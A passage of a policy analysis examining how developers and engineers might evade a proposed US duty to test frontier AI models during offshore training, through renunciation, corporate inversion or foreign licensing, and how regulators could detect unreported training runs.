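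The tax treats the person as having sold everything the day before leaving. In 2026 the first $910,000 of gain is exempt. An engineer who owned $10 million of shares that had cost her $1 million would owe tax on $8.09 million. At the top federal rate of 23.8 percent on long-term gains, she would owe about $1.9 million.

The exit tax is a weaker deterrent than it sounds because it mostly makes her pay sooner. She would have owed a similar amount whenever she sold the shares as a citizen, and she can postpone payment by providing security and paying interest. An engineer whose wealth and tax payments are below the limits owes nothing.

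Other losses may matter more. She would need a visa to work in California again, and might not get one. Her renunciation would not relieve the developer of liability for any stage she worked on. A multi-year restriction like Taiwan's could still legally bind her, but the United States would struggle to enforce it against a foreigner abroad.

### Moving the parent company

A US developer could try to stop being a US company by placing a new foreign parent above it, but the tax code has made this unattractive since 2004. If the old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new parent, the United States taxes the parent as an American company. If they own between 60 and 80 percent, it treats the parent as foreign but limits the tax benefits for ten years. Groups with at least a quarter of their staff, assets and income in the new country are exempt.

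A developer worth $400 billion would have to merge with a foreign company worth more than $100 billion to stay below 80 percent, and with one worth more than about $267 billion to get below 60 percent. American shareholders may also owe tax on their gains when they exchange their shares, even though they receive no cash. A founder with $5 billion of shares that cost almost nothing could owe about $1.2 billion.

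Such rules can work. In April 2016 the drug company Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with Allergan, which would have given it an Irish parent, two days after the Treasury tightened its regulations. But these rules apply only to tax. A foreign parent that is taxed as an American company is still foreign under most person-based controls, so a training law would need its own clause to cover such a parent.

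The duty could follow the bribery law, which covers any business whose main place of business is in the United States. The medical device maker Medtronic moved its legal home to Ireland in 2015 but kept its operational headquarters in Minnesota. A developer that did the same would still be covered. To escape the duty, it would also have to move its leaders and much of its work, which would be far more disruptive.

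Even then, the old Delaware company would usually continue to exist as a subsidiary that owned the code and existing models. Selling them to an affiliate abroad could trigger a 21 percent corporate tax on the gain, or $10.5 billion on a gain of $50 billion.

None of this stops founders who incorporate abroad from the beginning, and the falling cost of training makes that easier. The United States would then have to rely on those founders' need for American customers, investors and chips.

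### Handing the work to a foreign partner

A developer might license its training recipe (its code, data methods and settings) to an independent company abroad. That company would train the model with its own staff and either pay the developer royalties or send it a copy of the model.

Under the New York text, a developer that transfers all its intellectual property rights in a model also transfers its responsibilities to the recipient. That is reasonable within New York, but in a law on offshore training it would let a developer pass the duty to a foreign company that US officials might be unable to punish. The original developer should stay liable for any covered run that uses its recipe, unless the recipient is subject to equivalent tests.

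The developer could protect itself by writing the tests into the license, along with the right to audit the partner and cut off updates. Requiring an export license for the code would give the government another chance to impose conditions. Neither would help much once the recipe was public or the partner had everything it needed.

An all-foreign team inside the developer's subsidiary is a smaller problem, because the parent remains liable for its work. An independent company with an all-foreign team has no obligations to the United States. The US government could still restrict the company's supply of American chips, block its models from the US market or bar Americans from investing in it, but these measures would not necessarily stop a training run on chips the company already had.

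Low compute needs make this gap wider, because many more companies can afford a run of 10^26 operations than can afford the example run.

### How regulators would learn of a run

A developer's notice gives the government everything it needs to start asking questions about the training runs it lists, but the government may not know to ask about any run the developer leaves out.

Outside auditors could notice the omission. A White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Evaluators in California might see payments to the subsidiary, engineers being posted abroad and copies of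 the code. The law would have to extend their access to foreign affiliates, because a company could end a voluntary arrangement.

Complete computing records would make omissions harder. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log all its chip use in a database, with details such as the user, model, chip type and purpose. They think their basic method is too easy to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That error is small for a company's total use, but it could hide a single run. If it applied to the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent in a quarter, it would be about $600 million, more than the example run's entire computing bill.

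Suppliers provide another check. The owner of the data center knows its tenant, and chip export licenses could require the owner to report very large training jobs. Electricity use is also hard to hide. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its cooling, 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 115,000 American homes. But electricity use shows only that the chips are running, which could be to serve users rather than to train a model.

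Smaller runs would be hard to find this way. backslashN argued that Anthropic's disclosure was bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because developers may soon be able to build dangerous models on unmonitored clusters. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing dangerous abilities need. For a known American developer, regulators would have its records, auditors and perhaps whistleblowers as well as its power bills.

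### Whether the duty would drive talent away

Critics can point to people and companies that left to escape rules based on nationality. AMEC's founder seems to have given up his US citizenship and stayed with his Chinese company, and Manus moved to Singapore partly to avoid US investment restrictions. The US government's published list of people giving up citizenship or long-term residence had about 230 names in 2008 and about 5,400 in 2016. Between those years, Congress passed a law that made foreign banks report Americans' accounts, which led some banks to turn Americans away.

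The same figures also suggest that a testing duty would lead few people to give up their citizenship. Several million Americans live abroad, and almost all of them kept their citizenship despite annual taxes and paperwork. The duty would affect far fewer people, and less often. It would also let them keep their jobs, whereas the 2022 chip rule made some engineers choose between their employer and their citizenship.

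Anthropic supported SB 53 and now wants a lower threshold that it expects to cover more of its own models. It competes hard for researchers, so it evidently doesn't expect such rules to drive them away, though it may also hope the rules will slow its rivals. But this is weak evidence about how staff would react to the draft duty, because disclosure rules are less demanding than tests between stages.

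Harm to competitiveness may be the more serious drawback. According to the Congressional Research Service, US business groups accepted the narrow design of the outbound investment rule but worried that foreign companies would replace American ones in China. A developer delayed six weeks at every stage could fall behind a foreign rival, and its best engineers might leave for the faster project whether or not the law bound them personally.

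The design of the duty affects this risk. If engineers faced prison for misjudging a test, many might refuse to work on offshore runs or avoid American employers. A duty that falls mainly on the company gives them less reason to leave and gives foreign researchers less reason to turn down permanent residence, since a green card would add few personal obligations.
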